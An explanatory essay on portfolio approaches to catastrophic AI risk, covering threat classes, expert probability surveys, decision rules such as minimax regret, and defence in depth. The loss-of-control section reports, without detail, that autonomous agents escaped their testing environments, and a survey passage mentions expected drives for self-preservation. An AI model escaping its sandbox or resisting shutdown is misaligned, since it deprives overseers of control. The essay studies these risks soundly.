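# Managing catastrophic AI risk with a portfolio of measures under deep uncertainty

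## What does a portfolio approach mean, and why is the uncertainty deep?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) causes or enables harm on a national to global scale, up to human extinction. Researchers and governments disagree about how likely such harm is, what form it would take and when it might come. A portfolio approach is one way to act despite that disagreement. Governments, companies and other institutions combine several kinds of protective measure, expecting that some will fail or address the wrong danger. The term comes from finance, where an investor who cannot tell which company will do well buys shares in many and considers how their prices move together when choosing them.

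Proposals of this sort draw mostly on four kinds of measure, two of which are evaluation and societal resilience. Evaluation is structured testing of what an AI model can do or tends to do, used to inform a decision. In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new models because testing before release had not ruled out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries. Societal resilience is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. For instance, a hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can go on treating patients after an attacker locks its computers.

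Government capability means something specific a state can do in time, such as noticing within hours that an AI agent is running out of control on a network and ordering the data centre hosting it to shut down. RAND, an American research organisation, counts the management of large-scale AI risk among five "races" in which nations now compete, alongside the races for military power and economic adoption. The fourth kind of measure is international coordination. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, recommends that states draft emergency commitments in advance so that they can act quickly in a crisis, such as one involving AI-enabled biological weapons, although whether they use the drafts will still depend on political will at the time. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) is a recent package that includes all four kinds.

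In a portfolio, planners choose measures together, for how they perform as a set. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* is a database of more than 2,200 measures from 47 frameworks, with labels for who should carry out each one, at what stage and against which risk. Someone who picked the ten individually most effective entries from a list like that could end up with ten measures that all depend on the same thing, such as a test that detects a dangerous ability before the model's release. If the test missed the ability, all ten would fail. The value of each measure in a portfolio therefore depends on what else is in the set, and a measure that looks mediocre by itself may be worth including because it works in the futures where the others do not. For example, offline hospital records may look much less useful than a good safety test, but they can still help if the test fails.

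### The threats

Four classes of threat dominate the discussion. Two are forms of misuse. People could use AI to make or improve a biological weapon, or to mount cyberattacks faster and more cheaply. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing for American policymakers from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), lists both, along with chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons and the manipulation of public information.

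Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. Small-scale precursors exist. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) mentions recent incidents in which autonomous agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their testing environments. Such escapes are far from catastrophic, and one point of dispute is how much we can learn from them about catastrophe.

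The last class is concentration of power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument that this could happen without a coup. States and firms today need human labour, thought and consent to function, which gives ordinary people some influence over them through strikes, purchases and votes. That influence would weaken as AI replaces people.

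The classes of risk need different protections, and these can conflict. Screening synthetic DNA orders does not stop a government from using AI to entrench itself. Strict state control over the strongest models might make a biological attack harder but also make it easier to concentrate power.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Frank Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for cases where one can measure the odds. A fire insurer does not know which house will burn, but past fires show roughly how many in ten thousand will, so grouping the houses makes the insurer's yearly cost fairly steady. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group, because "the situation dealt with is in a high degree unique".

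Knight recognized that people put numbers even on unique situations. They express an opinion about the future as a number of successes in a number of trials, then feel about it as they would about any other odds. Knight thought that for a single decision taken in isolation, it makes no difference to conduct whether the odds are measured or only estimated in this way. But he found it hard to imagine an intelligent person treating any decision as wholly isolated, except one that stakes their whole fortune or life. A decision that risks global catastrophe is such an exception for everyone at once, because there would be no further cases to average out a bad result.

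Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, is more hopeful about measurement. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would be useful because someone would have to describe a loss in detail and estimate its size in money. But that estimate wouldn't show how likely the scenario is, so a premium for an unprecedented event would still rest on what is, in Knight's terms, an opinion expressed as a probability.

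Deep uncertainty goes beyond that of Knight's businessman, who lacks the odds but knows what he is selling and that he wants a profit. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the model of how the driving forces relate to each other, the probabilities of the key variables, and the value of the possible outcomes. A policy tuned to planners' best guess may then fail at the first surprise, so Lempert and colleagues look for robust policies, which perform acceptably across a wide range of futures. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that under such conditions expert advice given as predictions can undermine trust and hinder good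 decisions.

Cyberattack is a good test of whether AI risk is deeply uncertain, because it is the threat with the most data. Régis and colleagues point out that we may know that advanced AI systems can assist with certain cyber tasks and still be unable to estimate how much more frequent or severe attacks across an economy will become. Suppose an evaluation shows that a model can find a flaw in a widely used program and write the code to exploit it. Whether attacks rise depends on how many people wanted to attack and lacked only the skill, whether defenders run the same model first, and how quickly hospitals and power companies install the fix. It may also depend on whether criminals were limited by the difficulty of breaking in or by something else, such as laundering the ransom.

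Analysts may disagree about whether an AI model helps attackers or defenders more, and therefore about whether successful attacks will increase or decrease. Better statistics on last year's attacks will not settle this, because the dispute is about how AI affects attack and defense. Even two analysts who agree on the mechanism have no earlier period with comparable AI from which to estimate the size of the effect. If they agreed on that too, they could still disagree about what to do. One may regard restrictions on open-weight models (AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) as a grave loss of freedom and competition, while the other regards them as a minor inconvenience.

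### How far the experts disagree

Some researchers express their view as p(doom), their subjective probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites estimates of 0% from Yann LeCun, about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, and almost 100% from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. All five have spent years working on AI or its dangers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the difficulty of estimating p(doom) to the absence of any historical data or standard method. "Doom" may also mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, so two people with different numbers may be estimating different events.

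Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for reasons for the spread. Field e-mailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and reports 111 respondents. They rated their agreement with nine statements and were not asked for probabilities. Some 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so a fair number must have agreed with both. About half expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge in sufficiently advanced systems, and about a third thought that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

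The answers fell into two clusters, which Field labels the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" views of AI. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), safety researchers averaged 1.3 on the off-switch statement and academics averaged 2.9. The disagreement over probability therefore stems from a disagreement over what kind of thing an advanced AI system would be. This is disagreement about the model, in the sense used by Lempert and colleagues.

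Field suspects that sceptics are often unfamiliar with the arguments. Only 21% of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation. But the evidence that unfamiliarity explains scepticism is thin. Familiarity with the idea correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that the risks are overstated, and the correlation may arise because worried people seek out the literature. Field also had respondents read a short passage partway through the survey, and the passages on AI danger barely changed their views. The response rate was about 10% and the sample included at most about ten safety researchers, so the existence of two clusters is a more reliable result than the percentages, which are a poor guide to the profession as a whole.

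For actual probabilities there is the larger survey by Saeri and colleagues, a Delphi study: experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise over several rounds. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks within their own expertise, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The experts did this twice, first on the assumption that nobody adds new AI-specific protections and then on the assumption of pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. These are the panel's average probabilities of catastrophe in the categories nearest to the four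 threats:

| Category | No new protections (95% interval) | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Misalignment (AI systems pursuing unintended goals) | about 17% | 9% |

The intervals apply to the panel's average, and individual experts differed widely. They disagreed most about the probability of the catastrophic level, especially for risks without historical precedent, such as misalignment and the centralisation of power. The figures should not be added together, because the categories overlap and Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it is that at least one catastrophe occurs.

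The survey averages may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. The survey's definition of "catastrophic" is also broader than the word suggests, since a financial loss can qualify even if nobody dies. Saeri and colleagues contrast their results with those of forecasting tournaments. One tournament set its threshold at 800 million deaths, and its estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The highest figure in the table is at least sixty times larger than these estimates. Some of the gap comes from the definition and some from who answered, but nobody has worked out how much each contributes.

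The scale depends on value judgments that people disagree about. Saeri and colleagues had to place "authoritarian lock-in" on the same level as a million deaths, and they concede that a hundred million might be more accurate. More data would not settle how many deaths lock-in should count as.

### The evidence dilemma

A government that waits for experts to agree is also making a choice. Bengio and colleagues call its position an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Acting early can entrench a measure that does not work, or burden a useful technology to guard against a danger that never comes. Waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed, in the worst case until a disaster provides that evidence.

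Exposure to AI grows while governments wait for evidence. Régis and colleagues quote OECD figures showing that the share of firms using AI in member countries rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. AI companies also know more about their models than governments do, so the firms a government might regulate hold some of the evidence it is waiting for. But early rules can be hard to correct once agencies and companies have organized their work around them, and a false alarm makes the next warning harder to believe.

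Acting without proof is easier to justify when a precaution has few drawbacks and can be reversed. The companies that added biological safeguards in 2025 had no proof that their models would help a novice build a weapon, but they could not rule it out. They could relax the safeguards later if better tests were reassuring. The decision is harder when a measure has major drawbacks, as an international halt to the training of stronger models would. Supporters of a halt argue that governments could lift it, whereas nobody can undo an extinction. Opponents answer that lost years of medical progress, or a lead lost to less careful rivals, may also be irrecoverable. Forecasts of when far more capable systems will arrive also differ widely, which limits their help in deciding.

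Another response is to make the decision depend less on the forecast. Régis and colleagues present a *Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers* in an article of 4 December 2026 on the AI policy blog of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. The article expresses their own views, not the OECD's. Three researchers developed the guide with the support of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The guide's approach is that policymakers should not focus only on predicting probabilities and impacts to find the optimal policy. They could also strengthen society's resilience by reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far a harm spreads, and keeping the capacity to adapt as knowledge changes. For example, hospitals with offline records will cope better whether AI doubles the number of cyberattacks or multiplies it by ten, so a health ministry can see the benefit of such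 records without knowing which will happen.

That seems right for cyberattacks on hospitals, but prediction is still necessary. A ministry with a limited budget must choose between servers and vaccines, and its choice will involve a rough judgement about which shock is likelier. The advice also fits some threats better than others. A country can absorb a wave of ransomware and learn from it, but nobody would be in a position to adapt after extinction or an irreversible loss of control. Protection against those two has to work beforehand, by stopping a dangerous system in time or by not building it.

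## Why choose a mix of measures instead of the best one?

A ministry that must choose between backup servers and vaccines could estimate how much harm each would prevent and put all its money into the better one. The chance that the estimate is wrong is not enough reason to split the money, just as a walker who doesn't know which of two roads is shorter gains nothing by walking half of each.

Splitting a budget across measures makes sense if extra spending on a measure achieves less and less, if the measures go wrong independently so that their errors partly cancel, or if the planner has no credible probabilities with which to rank them. Economists have based a separate argument on each condition, and a planner can accept one argument and reject the others.

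### Diminishing returns

The least controversial argument involves no fear of risk. Imagine a planner who simply maximises expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. The planner has $40 million to spend, in steps of $10 million, on testing AI models or on backup systems for hospitals, and expects each step to avert this much harm, in arbitrary units:

| | First $10m | Second | Third | Fourth |
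|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Hospital backups | 35 | 20 | 10 | 4 |

Step for step, testing averts more harm than backups, but four steps of testing avert 100 units of harm, while two steps of testing and two of backups avert 135. The planner reaches this mix by always buying whichever next step has the highest return. With smaller steps, the planner would continue until the last dollar spent on testing averted as much harm as the last dollar spent on backups, a condition economists call equal marginal returns.

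Returns tend to fall because people do the easiest things first. Testers begin with the dangers they already know how to look for, and a health ministry begins with the largest hospitals.

The resulting mix need not be balanced. If the fourth step of testing still averted 40 units, the planner should spend everything on testing. The best mix also depends on the budget, and a planner with only $10 million should spend all of it on testing. The argument is of little use to people who cannot agree on the numbers in the table.

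### Instruments of uncertain strength

In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967), the economist William Brainard found that when a government does not know how strongly its policies will work, the best policy generally uses all the available instruments, even if there is only one target.

Suppose that a government wants to close a gap of 1, which could be a shortfall in national output or in the protection of a power grid. One unit of an instrument closes 1 unit of the gap on average. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, is 0.5, so the instrument may well close only half a unit, or one and a half. The government counts its loss as the square of the remaining gap or overshoot, which makes a miss of 0.4 four times as bad as a miss of 0.2. If it uses an amount *x* of the instrument, its expected loss is:

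(1 − *x*)² + 0.25*x*²

The first term is the gap that remains on average. The second is the loss from chance error, which grows as the government uses more of a tool whose strength is unpredictable. The sum is smallest at *x* = 1/1.25 = 0.8, where the loss is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. Using the full unit would close the gap on average, but the loss would rise to 0.25. *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy* (Williams, 2013) derives the same rule for a central bank's response to a fall in demand. If the average effect of interest rates is twice its standard deviation, the bank should respond 80% as strongly as it would under certainty. If the two are equal, it should respond 50% as strongly.

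Now give the government a second instrument with the same average and standard deviation, whose errors are independent of those of the first. Using *x* of each, it expects a loss of:

(1 − 2*x*)² + 0.5*x*²

The best choice is *x* = 4/9, or about 0.44 units of each instrument, and the loss falls to 0.11. When one instrument has less effect than expected, the other often does not, so the errors partly cancel. The government can therefore act more strongly, using 0.89 units in total instead of 0.8.

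The full gain requires the two instruments to be independent. If they are perfectly correlated, so that both are strong or both are weak, they act as a single instrument, and the loss is 0.20 whether the government uses 0.4 of each or 0.8 of one. At a correlation of 0.5, the loss from using both is about 0.16.

Williams describes a case in which a second instrument does the same job as the first with more uncertainty. A central bank can stimulate the economy by cutting interest rates or by buying bonds. In Williams's model, bond purchases work through the same channel as interest rates, so they share all the uncertainty about that channel and add some of their own. The bank should therefore cut rates as far as it can before buying any bonds. A comparable AI policy might be a licensing scheme that relies on the same model tests as companies' own safeguards and adds uncertainty about enforcement.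 The scheme would be worth adding only after the safeguards had been strengthened as far as possible.

Brainard's result also implies that a government with a single instrument of uncertain effect should do less than it would under certainty. But *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, finds that the best policy may be more aggressive if the main uncertainty is how long a disturbance will last. Someone who fears that a loss of control over AI would be permanent can therefore accept Brainard's mathematics without concluding that governments should act gently.

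The argument also assumes a squared loss, meaning that a gap twice as large does four times as much harm. If it did only twice as much harm, and there were no danger of overshooting, the government should care only about the average and would have no reason to prefer two instruments to one. A squared loss seems plausible for ordinary cyberattacks, because hospitals can cope with a few failures at a time but are overwhelmed by many. It is much less clearly right for extinction, since an outcome cannot get worse once everyone is dead.

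### Choosing without probabilities

Brainard's government knows the average effect of each instrument and how much that effect varies. Under deep uncertainty, a planner may know only the best and the worst that a measure could do. For such cases, Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, proposes a rule called minimax regret. The regret of a choice in a given future is the gap between what it achieves and what the best choice for that future would have achieved. The planner works out the largest regret that each possible choice could lead to, and takes the choice for which it is smallest.

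Suppose that the whole budget, spent on a well-understood measure, would avert 40 units of harm. Spent on an untried measure, it would avert anywhere from 0 to 100. Let *z* be the share that goes to the untried measure. If that measure turns out to be worth 100, the planner will regret every dollar spent on the known one, and the regret is (100 − 40)(1 − *z*). If it turns out to be worthless, the regret is 40*z*. Raising *z* shrinks one regret and enlarges the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

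*z* = (100 − 40)/(100 − 0) = 60%

The planner then faces a regret of at most 24, whatever happens.

Other decision rules lead to quite different budgets. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst case is best. A planner who follows it spends nothing on the untried measure, because that measure's worst case is 0 and the known one always averts 40. A planner who maximises expected value needs only a single best estimate for the untried measure, and spends the whole budget on it if the estimate is above 40, since every dollar does more good there, and nothing on it if the estimate is below 40.

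| Decision rule | Share for the untried measure | Harm averted if that measure is worth 0 | Harm averted if it is worth 100 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, estimate above 40 | 100% | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Expected value, estimate below 40 | 0% | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Maximin | 0% | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Minimax regret | 60% | 16 | 76 | 24 |

The case for mixing therefore depends on the decision rule, because the two measures are the same in every row. Their returns are linear, meaning that each dollar spent on a measure achieves as much as the last, so diminishing returns are not a reason to mix them.

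In the 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls it a mistake to choose a plan that minimises regret instead of one that maximises impact. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) In the example, a planner whose best estimate for the untried measure is 50 expects to avert 50 units by backing it fully, but only 46 by splitting the budget 60 to 40 to minimise regret. Minimax regret also ignores likelihood, so a value of 100 counts as much as a value of 0, even if nearly everyone finds 100 far-fetched.

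One reply is that a government often has no single best estimate to maximise with. Suppose that half of its advisers expect the untried measure to avert 60 units and the other half expect 20. If the government follows one side, the other will think it has lost 20 units of protection. Minimax regret, with 20 and 60 as the bounds, leads to an even split, and each side then thinks the government has lost only 10. This is a fair description of the problem for the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed, who disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. But it justifies the split as a compromise between people, so an individual with a single considered estimate can still reasonably side with Ord.

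Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that if neither option is at least as good as the other in every possible future, a choice, including one made by the rule, can be shown to be reasonable by some criterion but not optimal. A planner could claim to have found the optimum by accepting one theory and rejecting the rest, but Manski considers such a claim fragile.

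A more practical weakness of minimax regret is that its answer depends on the bounds the planner sets. If advocates persuade the planner that the untried measure might avert 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, its share rises from 60% to 96%. If critics persuade the planner that it might backfire and cause 60 units of harm, its share falls from 60% to 37.5%. The danger is greatest for measures against extinction, because enormous benefits are easy to imagine and hard to rule out. Planners who use minimax regret therefore still face arguments over forecasts, but about the range of outcomes instead of their probabilities.

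### When the worst cases differ

Maximin can favor a mix of measures. Manski imagines a new disease, x-pox, that infects everyone in a community and kills all who go without effective treatment. Doctors have two treatments. They know that one works, but not which one, and that taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone survives or everyone dies. If it gives each treatment to half the people, exactly half survive.

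An agency following maximin would choose the even split, because it guarantees more survivors than any other choice. The two treatments cannot both fail, so each protects against the other's worst case. In the budget example, splitting the money offered no such protection, because the known measure had no bad case. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarises a related result by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal. If a planner is highly and about equally unsure about all the options, dividing the budget evenly among them comes close to the highest worst-case expected value. Doing nothing is then another uncertain option and gets no more than its equal share. AI policy may be closer to this situation than to the budget example, because hardly any measure against an unprecedented catastrophe has a well-established effect.

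Manski does not insist that the agency should split. Splitting guarantees that half the community dies, which is a terrible result, and one can reasonably argue for giving everyone the same treatment instead. The argument for splitting is stronger if the disease arrives in two waves, because doctors can see which half of the first group survives and give everyone in the second wave the treatment that worked.

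The same thing can happen more gradually. In another of Manski's examples, a school district tries a summer programme to prepare pupils for high school. Pupils who don't attend complete 2.7 of the four grades on average. The district initially knows nothing about the programme's effect, so under minimax regret it assigns 32.5% of pupils to the programme. As results come in over four years, the range of possible effects narrows, and the share rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%. A government could learn about hospital backups in this way, by comparing how hospitals with different systems recover from ransomware. It could not learn which measure prevents extinction this way, because extinction would leave no one to apply the results.

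Another limit is that in the disease example, each patient's survival depends only on that patient's own treatment, so treating half the people has half the effect. Manski warns that climate policy is different. Governments could vary carbon taxes between households, but all the emissions would affect the same planet. Many AI measures resemble carbon taxes in this way. If a country required safeguards on only half of all open-weight models, a terrorist would download one from the other half.

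Minimax regret can favour a split even when a measure's effects are not strictly proportional to spending. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, shows that it does so in a large class of problems where welfare is not linear, and *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) finds that planners who penalise the square of regret may also divide people between treatments. But some decisions cannot be split, such as whether a legislature makes a licence compulsory. In the budget example, a planner who must choose all or nothing would back the untried measure, because the largest possible regret is then 40 instead of 60, though a split would have reduced it to 24. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) gives the general rule that the planner chooses whichever option would have received more than half in a split. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022)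 shows that being unable to split always raises the largest possible regret when it is unclear which option is better.

### A catastrophe happens once

All three arguments resemble advice to investors, a comparison Manski makes explicitly. In both cases, choosing a mix means accepting some error to avoid a massive one.

But investors have advantages that governments lack here. They invest over many years, gains in one place make up for losses in another, and they can estimate from past prices how their holdings move together. Diversification also helps them catch rare successes. *Most donors get risk wrong* (Lewars, 2026) cites a study by Hendrik Bessembinder of about 26,000 American shares since 1926, in which 4% of the companies accounted for the market's entire net gain. Lewars, who manages a charitable fund and so has an interest in the conclusion, applies the same thinking to donations.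 If one grant in 25 is a great success, a donor who makes five grants has an 82% chance of no great success. By the same arithmetic, a donor needs to make 17 grants for an even chance of at least one.

None of that carries over directly to extinction, because success in cyber defence does not make up for a pandemic that kills everyone. Knight's fire insurer can pool risk across thousands of houses, but humanity can't pool the risk of extinction because there is only one humanity.

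But neither Brainard's argument nor Manski's depends on repeating the decision. Brainard's government closes a single gap once, and its errors cancel because it uses two instruments at the same time. Manski's agency makes one decision about one x-pox epidemic. In both cases, the planner averages across measures within the one future that occurs.

Because extinction is all-or-nothing, the case for a mix can be even stronger. Suppose humanity faces two independent dangers, each with a 50% chance of being fatal, and the budget could either eliminate one or halve both. Eliminating one leaves a 50% chance of survival. Halving both leaves a 75% chance of surviving each, and so a 56% chance of surviving both. Protection against one danger is worth more when the other is less likely to kill everyone, so splitting the budget equally is best even though returns are linear and the planner only wants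 to maximise the probability of survival.

A single measure can also be better than a mix. If the same money could eliminate the first danger but cut the second only from 50% to 45%, the planner should spend all of it on the first. The comparison with finance does not show which case applies, because no market supplies the numbers.

### Measures that need a minimum scale

Many protective measures do almost nothing until they reach a certain size. A DNA-screening rule that covers half of the suppliers may just send an attacker to the other half. A government team that can notice a rogue AI agent within hours needs staff at night and on weekends, so a team a quarter of the size would be less than a quarter as useful. In these cases, each extra dollar achieves more than the last, at least at first, and spreading money thinly is a poor use of it. If four measures each need $30 million before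 they have any effect, dividing $40 million equally among them achieves nothing.

A small change in how much protection measures provide can determine whether it is better to split a budget between them or spend it all on one. Suppose a country needs at least 1 unit of protection to avoid a disaster, and can invest in two measures that each have an independent 50% chance of working. A measure that works provides 2 units if it gets the whole budget and 1 unit if it gets half. Splitting the budget gives a 75% chance of success, because either measure is enough, while funding only one gives 50%. Now suppose a measure that works provides only 1.5 units with the whole budget and 0.75 with half. If the budget is split, both measures have to work, so the chance of success falls to 25%, while funding only one still gives 50%.

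Supporters of an international halt to the training of stronger models can argue for concentrating effort on it, because a halt that binds only some of the leading developers may provide little safety. But supporters of resilience could make the same case for a vaccine factory that is useful only once it can supply a whole country, so the argument does not show which measure deserves the concentrated effort.

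Minimum scale limits how many measures a portfolio can include more than it weakens the case for having one. With $40 million the planner can afford one of the four measures, and with $120 million all of them. Once a measure has passed its threshold, its returns will probably start to diminish, and the original argument for spreading money across measures applies again. A government should therefore leave out measures it can't fund past their thresholds, even if they look good on a list.

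Increasing returns do not always favour a single measure, because one measure can increase the returns of another. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) describes a study by Robalino and Lempert that compared carbon taxes alone with carbon taxes plus subsidies for new energy technology. The combination could do better if people had different preferences and either the technology became cheaper with scale or its adopters learned something about its value. Increasing returns were then part of the reason to use both measures, because the subsidy helped the technology reach the point where it could spread.

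One line of research can also make another more useful. The Future of Life Institute's *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017) recommended research on both defining an AI system's goal directly and having the system learn it from human feedback. Direct definition was unlikely to succeed by itself, according to the article, but it could show researchers what the learning methods should try to approximate. Someone judging the two approaches separately might have dropped direct definition.

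### The individual donor and the whole community

Because a patient with x-pox can take only one treatment, they can't divide their risk as the community can. Advice that is sound for the community may therefore be useless to its members.

Something similar is true of money. *Giving your all*, a *Slate* article by Landsburg (1997), argues that small donors who care only about the recipients should choose a single charity. Suppose a donor plans to give to CARE, an aid organisation, today and to the American Cancer Society tomorrow. If a stranger gave the same sum to CARE this morning, the donor would hardly switch today's gift to the American Cancer Society. The donor's own gift to CARE does no more good than the stranger's, so it is no reason to switch tomorrow either.

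*The one charity theorem* states this mathematically. Diminishing returns barely affect a small gift, so each dollar of it does practically the same amount of good. The best choice is then to give everything to whichever charity does the most good per dollar. This holds even if the donor is uncertain about the charities, because the donor can include that uncertainty in the estimate of how much good a dollar does. In the earlier table, a small gift stays within a single step. *Philanthropic diversification*, an overview of the subject, notes that the argument fails when the gift is very large or the chosen charity is very small, because the gift then reaches the next step.

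A small donor therefore helps most by improving the world's portfolio rather than balancing their own. Suppose the ideal split of global spending is half on testing and half on resilience, but the world currently spends 80% on testing. A donor with $1,000 would help more by giving it all to resilience than by giving $500 to each. The same reasoning applies to a person choosing a career, and to a small country that could become the world's best at one neglected task instead of setting up a weak version of every US institution.

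Todd's *What would actually reduce AI risk* takes roughly this approach in a list of 11 priorities. Todd thinks no single solution can guarantee safety. Todd judges a measure first by whether it helps, or at least does no harm, according to many different views of the problem, and second by how neglected it is relative to how much good it could do. By Todd's count, only some thousands of people work full-time on such measures, while more than 100,000 work on making AI more powerful. If that is right, most of the measures are still at the stage where an extra person makes the most difference.

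To fill gaps, a donor needs a view of the ideal portfolio and information about everyone else's spending. And if a thousand donors read the same article about a neglected field, they may all move their money there and create a gap elsewhere. Pooled funds can help with both problems, because a fund's managers see many applications and can move money as needs change. Lewars also suggests a pooled fund to the donor with five grants. A reader of Lewars's article asked why donors shouldn't give everything to the opportunity with the highest expected value. Lewars replied that this was defensible but that backing a spread of promising candidates was better. For a donor who cares only about results, the theorem supports the reader's view, unless the fund's managers are better at finding good projects. But Lewars is right about the fund itself, because it is large enough to meet diminishing returns.

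Ord treats time in a similar way. Wiblin, the interviewer, reports that Ord's median date for AI that could take over the world, or at least double the pace of scientific progress, is 2038, but that Ord cannot rule out its arrival within nine months. Ord wants governments to guard against an early arrival while also building institutions and treaties that may take many years. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought, Ord argues that uncertainty about dates matters for an individual's choices and even more for the shared portfolio. One researcher can sensibly work only on emergency plans for next year if someone else is working on the treaty for 2038. Ord can reject minimising regret and still favour a mix because a planner who maximises impact will spread effort over early and late dates if returns diminish within each.

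### Political attention

The arguments so far treat money as the scarce resource. For many AI measures, the scarce resource may instead be the attention of ministers and legislators, which is harder to divide. A government can give four agencies $10 million each. But if it sends four difficult bills to parliament in the same session, opponents may block all of them, even if one bill with the head of government's full support might have passed. A difficult bill needs a minimum amount of attention to pass, which is a reason to concentrate on fewer measures.

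However, measures differ greatly in how much political attention they need. A health ministry can pay for offline hospital records out of its ordinary budget with little outside notice, while a treaty needs the attention of heads of government. Dropping the hospital records would save money but free up hardly any of the attention needed for the treaty. Planners can therefore spread money widely while concentrating political effort on one or two demands.

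Attention also varies over time. Todd thinks a significant slowdown of AI development is unlikely now, but that political will may grow as AI becomes more powerful and less popular, or may appear suddenly after an event such as the escape of an AI system. Todd therefore recommends working out now how a slowdown would operate and how countries would verify it. Specialists can do most of that work while politicians are busy with other things. Chatham House similarly wants states to draft emergency commitments before they need them.

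Someone who thinks the danger is close may find a mix of measures too relaxed. Modest measures can give politicians an excuse to put off harder ones, and a campaign with 11 demands makes it easier for them to meet only the easiest. This risk is real, but its size depends on each country's politics. A first law may exhaust the public's interest, or it may create an agency whose staff then press for a second one.

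## When do layers of protection fail together?

Defence in depth means placing several protective layers in sequence, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. A nuclear power station, for example, has equipment that rarely breaks, instruments that show when it does, and plans for an emergency. Additional layers help only if they do not simply fail whenever the first does, just as a second instrument helped Brainard's government because its errors did not simply repeat those of the first.

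### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, sort protection into three layers. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to begin. Response stops it from becoming global. Resilience, which they define narrowly, stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Against an engineered virus, for example, screening DNA orders is prevention, quarantine is response, and a remote community with its own food is resilience.

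The probability *p* that a danger causes extinction is then:

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that the danger gets past prevention, *g* the chance that it then gets past response, and *e* the chance that it then gets past resilience as well. If these are 20%, 10% and 5%, their product, *p*, is 0.1%. Halving any one of the three halves *p* to 0.05%. Equal cuts in percentage points have unequal effects, since taking five points off *c* lowers *p* by a quarter, while taking five points off *e* eliminates the risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which probability they can halve most often.

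They usually recommend funding all three layers substantially, because returns diminish within each. This advice holds only if the budget is large enough to use up the cheap improvements and each layer has a decent chance of stopping the danger. Large asteroids fail the second condition. Once one has hit the Earth, people can do little to keep the disaster from becoming global, so *g* is close to 100%, and money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies instead.

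Although a halving is worth the same in every layer, its cost may differ. Suppose that the first halving of *c* costs $1 billion and each further one costs twice as much as the last, while halving *e* costs $20 billion. The planner should buy five halvings of *c*, for $31 billion, before spending anything on resilience, because the sixth, at $32 billion, is the first to cost more than halving *e*. The case for funding every layer therefore depends on how quickly costs rise in each, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave to later research.

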